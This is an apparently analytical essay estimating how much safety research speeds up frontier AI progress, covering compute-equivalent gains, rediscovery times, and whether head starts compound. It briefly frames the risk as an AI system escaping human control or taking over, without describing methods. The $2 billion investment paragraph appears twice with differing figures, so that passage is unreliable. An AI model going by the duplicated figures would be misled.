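Someone who cares only about when the frontier becomes dangerous will find catch-up gains nearly harmless. On this view, the main threat is an AI system that escapes human control, and a leading company will build the first system able to do so, so what followers can do at that point matters little. A paper that helps only followers doesn't change that date, unless competition or some later improvement leads to gains for the leaders too.

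Other people also care about how many actors have a dangerous capability and how much room the leader has to be careful. They think a catch-up gain does harm even if the frontier never moves. Misuse depends on what a model can do and who can get it, so a model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous when it is six months behind the frontier.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on which danger comes first. For cyberattacks, the evidence favours the second view, because open-weight models below the frontier can already do serious damage. For loss of control, the answer depends on whether the first dangerous system settles the outcome. If the leader's system takes over, or helps people build reliable defences, the followers arrive too late to matter. If the first company manages its system safely but the world still has no protection against a careless company's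 system, each later company that reaches the same level adds a new risk, and how soon it gets there matters.

How much a follower's gain matters also depends on what leaders do with their lead. A company four months ahead can pause for up to four months before the follower catches up, and a paper that speeds the follower up by two weeks shortens that possible pause by two weeks. That loss matters only if the leader would use the time to slow down rather than race. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview and the delays over safety that Mills reported suggest that companies sometimes slow down.

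Several companies are close together at the frontier, so the nearest rival usually limits how long any of them can wait, and a follower's progress makes little difference to the leader. That would change if the frontier developers agreed to pause together, or governments made them. The pause could then last only until followers outside it reached the same level. Those followers might take longer than their present lag suggests, because any that rely on distillation and copying would have nothing new to copy.

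## Turning a capability gain into days of frontier progress

A safety paper that offers frontier developers something new usually reports its side effect as a higher benchmark score or a cheaper training run. To convert that gain into time, we have to compare it with how fast the frontier is already moving. If the gain equals a week of normal progress, later systems can arrive about a week sooner.

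### From a gain to a number of days

Researchers usually make this comparison in units of training computation. Suppose a company uses a new technique to train a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its old methods would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ to produce an equally good model. The company's effective compute is then 2 × 10²⁶, and the technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is two. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function *f*(*C*), such that training with the technique on *C*/*f*(*C*) operations produces as good a model as the old method does on *C*. They let the gain depend on *C* because a technique can help large models more than small ones.

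The first step is to convert a benchmark gain into the factor by which computation would have to grow to produce the same gain. The careful way is to train models of several sizes with the old method and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the new score. A rougher way is to use a published estimate of how scores rise with computation. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much computation raises the log-odds of a score on MMLU-Pro by 0.789. Going from 70% to 71% raises the log-odds by 0.048, which would otherwise take about 15% more computation. Their estimate comes mostly from models below the frontier, though, and a developer can also raise a score by training on exam-like questions.

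Now suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *G* every year, and that every new training run adopts a technique with a gain of *g*. The frontier then reaches any given level earlier by *s* years, where *s* is the time ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same factor. That means *G*ˢ = *g*, and taking logarithms gives

*s* = ln(*g*) / ln(*G*)

If algorithms improve threefold each year and training computation grows fourfold, *G* is 12. A 1% gain then equals about 1.5 days of frontier progress, a 5% gain about 7 days, and a doubling about 102 days.

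These figures assume that the frontier lacks the technique and will adopt it. If *p* is the probability that it lacks the technique, and *a* is the probability that it would then adopt it, the expected acceleration in years is

*p* × *a* × ln(*g*) / ln(*G*)

If an author is 80% sure that every frontier developer already has the technique, and thinks adoption is 50% likely otherwise, then *p* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.5. These values reduce the seven days for a 5% gain to about 17 hours. This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes nobody else would have found the technique.

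### The latest growth rates

Training computation for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Anson Ho's best guess for software progress, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is a factor of 10 a year. This covers better data as well as better algorithms, and includes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Multiplying the two rates gives a *G* of 50, so a 5% gain is worth 4.6 days and a doubling 65 days. Each gain is worth fewer days than before because a faster field would have made the same progress sooner without it.

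Ho is very unsure of his guess, and his 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year. But the formula uses the logarithm of *G*, so large errors in the growth rates change the answer only modestly. If software improves twofold a year and computation grows fourfold, *G* is 8 and a doubling is worth 122 days. If software improves 50-fold and computation grows sixfold, *G* is 300, almost 40 times larger, but the number of days falls only to 44.

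The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check that doesn't require an estimate of *G*. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so one point is worth about 26 days. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models rose only 6 points a year, which would make a point worth 61 days.

To use the index this way, we need to know how many points a compute gain adds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated this from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used one recipe for models of different sizes, so their score differences mostly reflect compute. The study used an earlier scale, but we can convert its estimate to the current index because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have scores on both. The result is about 2.8 points for each doubling of compute. At 26 days a point, that equals about 72 days of frontier progress. Estimates from the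 individual generations range from 52 to 86 days.

This agrees well with the 65 days from the formula. It also requires no assumption about how much past progress came from algorithms, because it uses only the slope within a recipe and the overall trend. Its weakness is that none of those Llama models was a reasoning model, and the same increase in computation may add more or fewer points now.

By the same calculation, a 5% gain equals about 0.2 points. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which led the index in June 2026, is more than 6 points wide. An ordinary safety paper's effect would be too small to see in these data, so any estimate has to rely on the conversion.

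### Where the estimates of software progress come from

Growth in computation is the less controversial half of *G*. Epoch AI estimates it at 4 to 6 times a year (90% interval), but estimates for software differ much more.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. He said that frontier companies regularly find "compute multipliers", most of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times and a very few of about 10 times.

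More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated 6× per year, with results from 1× to 50× depending on the Llama generation it used for the slope. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025. But this second paper measured how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. Followers can reduce that compute by distilling existing models, so its rate is probably too high for *G*.

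All of these studies infer the rate from models that companies happened to build. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Ho also points out a flaw in his 2024 paper, which assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

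Ho still thinks software improves several-fold each year, partly because different methods support that estimate. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does far better on a broad exam. Ho reads this as an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Yet he finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone explain his guess of tenfold annual progress. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs aren't very different. He thinks that better data explains much of the gap and that some older inventions became more valuable as models grew.

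### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the familiar figures of 3 to 4 times a year agree only by coincidence. Of the three he examines, one comes from another paper by Gundlach's group and concerns the cost of running models, an improvement Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation. Drawing on Gundlach's experiments, he considers another figure, the eight-month halving time, an artefact of the method.

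Byrnes suspects that the last of these, Amodei's fourfold rate, involves double counting. Suppose a company trains at 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, which spend more time waiting for one another, and its speed drops to 40% of the maximum. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60%. Someone could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but it only lets the company use chips it has already counted as growth in computation. Multiplying both into *G* would count the same progress twice.

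Byrnes divides progress into five categories. The first is improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he thinks have raised efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The other four are longer inputs, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and changes, such as RLHF, that he doesn't think can be measured as efficiency gains. He therefore thinks software progress as a whole is much faster than 30% a year.

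Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a recent program for training a small language model. For $73, it can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, while training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from data. If so, the last three, which together make up the software gains, improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.9 a year. He chose these numbers to see whether his account could fit the facts, so they show only that such a fit is possible.

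Byrnes says he isn't an expert and has never trained a language model. A commenter on an earlier version listed about fifteen techniques that Gundlach's experiments hadn't tested, and Byrnes later raised his estimate for the first category from 3–5× up to 10×. Another commenter objected that Amodei had been describing the rate in 2025, when far more people were working on the problem than in 2018. Byrnes doubted that the rate had risen much, since the easiest improvements should have come first.

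### What the Gundlach experiments found

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Each one measured how much more computation a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters then needed to reach the same prediction error. Moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range gave the largest efficiency gain, 1.87 times. The modern optimiser, which decides how to adjust the model after each batch of text, gave 1.67 times, and a newer way of marking word order gave 1.44 times. Different schedules for the size of the optimiser's adjustments made a difference of less than 5%. All the tested changes together gave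 a gain of less than 10 times.

The next experiments varied the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that many language models used before Transformers, and with a "retro" Transformer that lacked four later refinements. Some prediction error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest fell with computation *C* as follows:

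- modern Transformer: *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³
- retro Transformer: *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁹
- LSTM: *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

As models grow, the two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements are worth about as much in a large model as in a small one. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017.

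The switch to the Chinchilla laws was the other change whose value depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from published formulas. The older rule for dividing computation between model size and text wasted little computation in the range where its inventors had tested it, but wasted more and more at larger scales.

Extrapolating to 2023 scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Together, these factors give a gain of about 1,300 times, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added.

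Both of those changes happened once. A researcher who compares each year's models with LSTMs will see algorithms improve every year, even if companies only build larger Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word. As these models grow, their advantage over LSTMs increases by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at an assumed factor of two, so a comparison with ordinary Transformers shows no progress.

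The total is fragile because the LSTM experiments stopped short of 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure extrapolates their trend by five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the fit to small models, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data or post-training. Ho notes that models had improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by old inventions becoming more valuable at larger scale.

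Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the missing experiments on data. They chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different pairings of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were worth 12 times as much computation, and six years of better recipes were worth 3.7 times as much. The joint improvement was 1.57 times a year. They give several reasons why this is lower than the usual threefold estimate, including that their models were too small to benefit from some inventions and that they left out data written by experts or generated by AI.

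### How the dispute changes the number of days

A new paper's gain is measured against today's methods, so *G* should be too. The 5-fold growth in computation already includes the benefits of building larger Transformers. Adding their growing lead over LSTMs would count some of that growth twice and make *G* too large.

If Patel and Han's 1.57 is a better guide to what new software adds, *G* is about 8 and each gain is worth more days. Someone who accepts the low estimates of algorithmic progress should therefore worry more about a technique with a known gain, although such techniques would be rarer than Amodei's description suggests.

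| Compute-equivalent gain | *G* = 8 | *G* = 12 | *G* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 days | 1.5 days | 0.9 days |
| 5% | 8.6 days | 7.2 days | 4.6 days |
| 20% | 32 days | 27 days | 17 days |
| 2 times | 122 days | 102 days | 65 days |
| 10 times | 404 days | 338 days | 215 days |

One of Amodei's small multipliers would be worth between two and a half weeks and a month of frontier progress, if the frontier didn't already have it. For gains of a few per cent, a reasonable rule of thumb is a day or two of progress per percentage point.

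*G* will also change. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If that trend continued, companies would reach the limit around 2027. Unless they used more chips to make up for runs no longer getting longer, computation would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and a doubling would be worth 71 days instead of 65 in the fastest case.

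### Where the conversion breaks down

The largest errors are likely to come from *g*, because a researcher with a modest budget measures it on a small model, while the largest training run known to Epoch used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a technique is worth 5% at 10¹⁹ operations and each tenfold increase in compute adds another 5%, compounding. At the frontier the technique would be worth 53%, or 40 days with *G* at 50, compared with fewer than five days calculated from the small experiment. If each tenfold increase instead took away 5%, the gain would be gone by 10²⁰ operations and no frontier developer would want the technique.

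Some gains grow with scale and others shrink. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models in which the gain grows. They disagree about its size, estimating 7 times at 10²² operations and 20 times at 10²⁰, but both estimates exceed the 2 times that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought also cites a paper on filtering out poor training data, which helps small models but can hurt very large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. An author can catch some of these problems by testing a technique at several sizes, although a slope as gentle as the one in the example would be hard to detect.

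Gains also overlap, so anyone who argues that small accelerations add up can't simply total the days from many papers. Measured one at a time, the four refinements missing from Gundlach's retro Transformer should have combined to make the modern one 3.55 times more efficient, but the actual difference was 1.33 times. With *G* at 50, the separate estimates add up to 118 days, while the combined improvement was worth only 27. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that parts of a system work best with other parts of their own generation, so replacing one alone does extra damage. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because another reading of the same experiments gives a combined gain of 2.7 times, which is still below 3.55.

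Some side effects, including much of what RLHF does, make a model more useful without obviously making it more capable. They may count as no gain if capability is measured by how well the model predicts text. Byrnes doubts that efficiency is the right scale for such changes. A commenter replied that a much smaller model with RLHF and later kinds of reinforcement learning can match a larger one without them, which does give a compute-equivalent gain. Any gain depends on the test used. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models' gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to about 10 times more compute, but the factor may differ for writing or running a laboratory.

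The overall index has the same limitation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics with 170 but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Someone who worries mainly about AI systems that do AI research should therefore convert a paper's gain on AI research tasks into days, even if the paper reports a more impressive gain on other tasks.

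Finally, adopting a technique takes time and computation. A company has to test it on large models before risking an expensive training run, and may then have to wait months for the next run. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computation to find and validate. If tests and adjustments use 2% of the computation that would have gone into training, a 5% gain shrinks to 2.9%, and 4.6 days become 2.7. A technique can also reduce the number of operations but slow the chips down. If it would make training 5% more efficient if chip speed stayed the same, but it lowers that speed from 40% of the maximum to 38%, the company gains nothing.

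## How soon others would have found the same thing

The conversion into days assumed that nobody else would have found the technique. Usually somebody would have, in which case the paper speeds up the frontier only until the time they would have found it. The *rediscovery time* is how long others would have taken to find the technique independently. It is hard to measure because, once the paper is published, people who might have found the technique themselves read about it and work on something else.

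### The share argument

In *AMA*, an online question session in spring 2021, a reader asked Paul Christiano to imagine that a century later his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to say what had happened. Christiano listed five possibilities in rough order of plausibility, the last being that his work had hastened dangerous AI.

He wrote further down the thread that this didn't worry him much, because he would be a small part of the effort to push AI forward even if he worked on it full-time. He wasn't trying to push it forward, and he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss out on if AI arrived sooner.

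Loose estimates from 2023 put the number of people working on AI at 300,000 and the number working on alignment at 300. If everyone contributed equally, a safety researcher who spent a year on capabilities would bring AI forward by 1/300,000 of a year, or just under two minutes, and the world would lose that much time for safety work. A year spent on alignment would instead add 1/300 of a year's safety progress, or about 29 hours. To cancel that benefit, the alignment work would have to speed up capabilities a thousand times as much as an average AI worker does in a year.

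The argument justifies only useful safety work. Christiano said he would be less comfortable if alignment research wasn't helping much, but that he would then have more important reasons to stop doing it.

Beth Barnes, a safety researcher who later founded METR, replied to Christiano that headcounts could be misleading. She argued that if people who worry about AI are broadly right, they must be right about some important things that most of the field has wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger group. She thought his overall point still stood, but that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine learning researchers.

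She doesn't say how much larger the group would be, and if it were ten times as large, the side effect would still be only a hundredth of the benefit. But contributions to AI progress seem very uneven. Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, suspect that steady growth in computation explains the regular pace of those gains better than a stream of new discoveries does. If so, most researchers in those years contributed less than an equal share and a few contributed vastly more. The share argument works poorly for an exceptional paper, though it works well for an ordinary one.

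### Steiner's crowd of ten

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (Charlie Steiner, 2023) tries to quantify a similar objection. The figures of 300,000 and 300 are Steiner's, but he thinks their ratio is the wrong comparison because hardly any of the 300,000 are working on the same problem as a given safety paper.

Steiner's example is robustness, which means getting a model to behave reliably on unusual inputs. An alignment researcher may need it as one step in a larger plan, while somebody else uses it to make a model more capable in new settings. Steiner counted about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of the sub-field. He then argued that many of those papers offered simple tricks for present-day products, and that somebody who takes superintelligence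 seriously would look for a different kind of robustness. He therefore reduced the effective count to about 10.

The count of 50 is too low because it covers only one conference. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) sorted by topic 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large conference. Of these, 1,000 were about adversarial robustness. If the share was the same every year, ICLR 2022 received about 95 such papers and accepted about 30. Other conferences published more, so a good paper was probably closer to a hundredth or two-hundredth of the sub-field.

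The step from 50 to 10 is a guess that assumes research aimed at superintelligence does more to bring it about than research aimed at products. This is plausible for some topics, but in Patel and Han's experiments better data helped more than better training recipes, and filtering text doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

Even with a crowd of 10, the acceleration may be small. If ten comparable papers appear each year, another one brings that line of work forward by about a tenth of a year, or five weeks. The effect on AI as a whole depends on the share of progress that comes from that line of work. If that share is 1%, the frontier moves by about nine hours. At a little over 3%, it moves by 29 hours, which would cancel an average safety researcher's contribution for the year. Steiner doesn't give this share, so his estimate can support either side.

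The estimate is also out of date. Steiner said the crowd was small because most AI research wasn't future-oriented. Several leading companies now openly try to build superintelligent systems, so taking the prospect seriously no longer gives safety researchers much of an advantage. The field has also grown. ICLR submissions rose from 3,422 in 2022 to 11,663 in 2025, and at that rate a crowd of 10 would have become 34 even if nobody's motives had changed.

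Some people in the safety community think the advantage persists. They argue that many researchers talk about very powerful AI only because it has become respectable, and that a few independent thinkers still work out what comes next. Even if that's true, many of those thinkers now work at frontier companies, which publish only some of what they find, so an outside author may have more competitors than is apparent from published papers. But if a competitor would have kept the same discovery secret, publishing it gives it to every company instead of just one.

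### The labour a paper saves

When others would soon have found a result, a paper mainly saves them the work of finding it. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method that five researchers at a frontier company would otherwise have found after three months. The paper saves 1.25 researcher-years. In a field of 5,000 researchers, that is 1/4,000 of a year's work, or about two hours of progress. These numbers are invented, but they show why an impressive result can have a tiny effect.

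The two-hour figure leaves out the three months during which the frontier has the method early. At the fastest growth rate in the earlier table, a method worth 5% could put the frontier up to 4.6 days ahead during that time. This direct advantage ends when the company would have found the method anyway, but the saved labour remains.

Several things could change the two hours:

- If four companies would each have found the method in secret, the paper saves all four teams the trouble, and the figure rises to about nine hours.
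- If the five researchers were ten times as productive as the average, it rises to 22 hours.
- Extra researchers may add less than average ones, as Christiano argued. If doubling the workforce makes progress only 41% faster, two hours become one.
- Finding a method takes experiments as well as people. If the search would have used 0.1% of the field's yearly computation for experiments, the paper also saves about nine hours' worth of that computation.

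None of these changes produces even one day. To get a large effect, the word "soon" has to be wrong.

### How often people make the same discovery

Many scholars have thought that discoveries rarely depend on one person. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that any discovery could be made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once need a special explanation. Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, two or more teams independently invented almost every one at nearly the same time. In his view, the exceptions often come from an accident or a failed experiment.

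But a list of famous simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person or team made. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count from a complete set, and the rates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project, which suggests about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared database, and for 2.9% of proteins, more than one team had been working independently. For American patents, the rate of disputes over who invented something first was about 0.02%.

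Clancy used these rates to estimate roughly how likely rediscovery is. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Nobody else might ever publish the idea in a randomly chosen paper.

Important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Protein structures that several teams solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the probability that it goes unfound for 20 years falls to 12%.

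In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter found still more duplication among about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or tried to build one, apparently independently. For 72, more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded.

But a second inventor can come many years after the first. Potter counts the transistor as a multiple invention because Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs sought its own patent. Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working transistor with the materials available, so the idea wasn't practical until other technology improved. A training method that needs more computation than anyone yet has could be delayed in the same way.

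*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 influential papers that later work cited in place of an older paper. It treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. The number of papers per predecessor had a long tail, with far more duplication in some cases than Merton's model of independent chance events would predict. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable once the conditions are right. That seems too strong, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without finding the same thing or appearing at about the same time. The long tail does suggest that an average rate of rediscovery is a poor guide to any single case.

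There is also evidence that some discoveries can go unmatched for decades. American and Soviet mathematicians worked partly in isolation from each other during the Cold War. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, it isn't clear that either side lacked the other's most important results.

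Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter's list includes some inventions of that kind and still shows a high rate of duplication, though he calls this weak evidence because he didn't separate those inventions from the rest.

Safety papers may be more likely than ordinary AI papers to contain discoveries that others would not have made soon. A researcher who examines a model for signs of deception is looking somewhere that people trying to raise benchmark scores have less reason to look. If the work happens to reveal a better way to train models, others could take a long time to find it. A method that raises a well-known benchmark score is likely to be rediscovered quickly, because many teams are already searching for one.

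### Whether machine learning is different

Huang looked for simultaneous discoveries among the ICLR papers by finding pairs from the same year whose later influence was similar. Huang started with 483,809 pairs and removed those with shared authors, few citations or no clear topic. Only four of the remaining 162 pairs were on the same topic. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) had earlier used a similar method in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. They examined 80 heavily cited candidate papers and found that 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics.

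This could mean that rediscovery in AI takes a long time, but Huang offers another explanation. AI researchers post their papers online well before a conference, so a team that sees its own idea in somebody else's paper can cite it and build on it instead of publishing a duplicate. Duplicates would then be rare even if the second team had been only a month behind. The method also misses a lot, because it requires each paper to have at least three citations from other ICLR papers. That requirement cut the candidates from 482,850 to 334, and many ICLR papers never receive three such citations.

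Other evidence suggests that researchers duplicate a good deal of each other's work. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning researchers should publish more negative results, says that even people in specialised sub-fields are bound to work on the same problems and reach similar conclusions. It estimates that the field produced more than 4,000 papers a month in 2023, with output doubling about every 23 months. *More of the same?* (2026) detected 139 pairs of papers with the same idea in 2025, 5.38 times the yearly average for 2015–2020. Its sample covers eight fields, including machine learning, and some of the increase could come from authors using the same AI tools.

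None of these studies measures how many weeks or months a frontier developer would have had to wait for the same finding. In one case, no rival released a reasoning model during the ten months that OpenAI kept o1 secret, although several did soon afterwards. So rediscovering a major advance can take close to a year or more, even when rich companies are competing, and it takes less time once they know that a method works.

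AI systems that do research could shorten this time further. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used a training technique to make language models forget well-known algorithms, then tested whether the models could reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and did best on algorithms with a simple structure or core idea. Frontier models have improved since those results from April 2026. Companies with such models can test many more ideas than their human staff could alone. When AI does part of the research, the 1.25 human researcher-years that a paper saves are also a smaller share of the total labour, so the paper saves others less time.

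### Research as an inefficient market

Christiano's claim that people would have developed RLHF anyway resembles the economic argument that, in an efficient market, somebody will already have taken any easy profit. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture replied that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. It thought this condition hadn't held in AI, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge and commercial pressure was weak before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

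Its example of chain-of-thought prompting illustrates how slowly an idea can spread. Players and developers around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a language model, knew the technique early. Once it became public, companies began training models to reason this way, and the models' abilities improved significantly. A safety paper that had clearly explained the technique two years earlier might have saved frontier developers much of the delay, even though somebody had already discovered it.

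The rediscovery time should run until a frontier developer would have learned of the technique and recognised its value, so an obscure discovery by hobbyists doesn't end it. This makes the interval longer than studies of simultaneous discovery imply, because they count a second discoverer whether or not anyone noticed.

Conjecture's reasoning gives less cause for worry about papers published now. Conjecture itself says that competition makes research more efficient, and far more money and people have entered AI since early 2023. Good ideas that take little computation to test probably no longer go unused for years. Companies could still overlook an idea that looks unpromising or takes a lot of computation to test. Conjecture also argued that early progress compounds, so even a short delay could be valuable, but the value of a delay depends on what happens after the others catch up.

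### Safety researchers who founded companies

Another objection to the share argument is that it leaves out the founding of AI companies. Some people in the safety community say their colleagues helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these two companies account for a huge part of the past decade's progress. If founding companies counts as capability work, safety-minded people did much more of it than you would expect from their numbers.

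The objection counts against any claim that the community as a whole has barely affected AI progress, but much less against the same claim about an individual paper. A new frontier company raises money, buys chips, hires staff and puts competitive pressure on its rivals, while a paper usually supplies a technique. Dividing Anthropic's achievements among safety researchers is therefore not a way to estimate the effect of an interpretability paper.

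A company's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and many of them would presumably have kept building large models there or elsewhere. Anthropic's net contribution is therefore less than the total of what it has built, though the extra money and competition may still have made it large.

People who think the danger has mostly passed argue that safety researchers had so much influence because few others took very powerful AI seriously. Investors and established companies now take it seriously, so persuading one more person matters less. Critics answer that independent thinking about what comes next still drives progress, and that Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than their rivals.

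If the critics are right, some safety writing could speed up AI without containing any technique, by persuading people to fund a company, join one or pursue a new goal. An author should estimate that effect separately, because benchmark scores and compute-equivalent gains don't measure it. The effect is probably small for a paper on detecting lies in a small model, but it might be large for an essay that convinces an investor that superintelligence is close and worth building first.

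## Whether a head start fades, lasts or grows

A technique that puts the frontier five days ahead today won't necessarily bring dangerous AI five days closer. The first dangerous system may be years away, and the head start could shrink or grow before then. Conjecture expected it to grow, arguing in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that a small early step can bring catastrophe significantly closer because progress builds on itself.

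### Conjecture's graph

Conjecture illustrated the argument with a hypothetical graph of AI capabilities over time. Progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach. The graph showed two curves in the exponential phase, one slightly higher early on. The gap between them widened, and the higher curve reached the first "lethal" AI system much sooner.

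Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that the step wasn't small, because on the graph it brought catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the time remaining. Another commenter estimated that the higher curve was about double the lower one when it reached the lethal level. If both curves had the same doubling time, the step doubled AI capabilities.

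Conjecture replied that it had only wanted to remind people that effects compound. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and that investment grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12 billion after ten years.

If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and that amount grows by 20% a year, it will reach about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if total investment started at $100 billion and also grew by 20% a year, the discovery would make the total 2% higher both at the start and ten years later. Ordinary growth takes about 40 days to add 2%, so investment would reach each later level about 40 days early throughout the ten years.

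### When the head start lasts

Shah argued that if capabilities grow exponentially, compounding doesn't change the time saved, which is just how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

The same is true of many other growth curves. Suppose the rate of progress depends only on the current level of capability, *C*, so that d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*). As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, the time needed to get from today's level *C*₀ to a later level *C*′ is

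*t* = ∫ d*C* / *f*(*C*), integrated from *C*₀ to *C*′

A one-off gain that lifts capability from *C*₀ to *C*₁ removes the part of the integral between those two levels. It doesn't change the rest, so it saves the same amount of time in reaching any target above *C*₁.

For example, at the fastest growth rate used earlier, effective compute rises 50-fold each year, so 100 units become 5,000 after a year. A 5% gain at the start raises those figures to 105 and 5,250. The gap widens from 5 units to 250, but the improved path stays 4.6 days ahead.

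One commenter on Conjecture's post thought a head start might lengthen if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that it accelerates until the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. Ord's integral shows that it wouldn't, provided the rate of growth depends only on the level of capability.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI does all AI research and each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. A discovery that supplied the first doubling immediately would bring every later doubling forward by the same 4.5 months.

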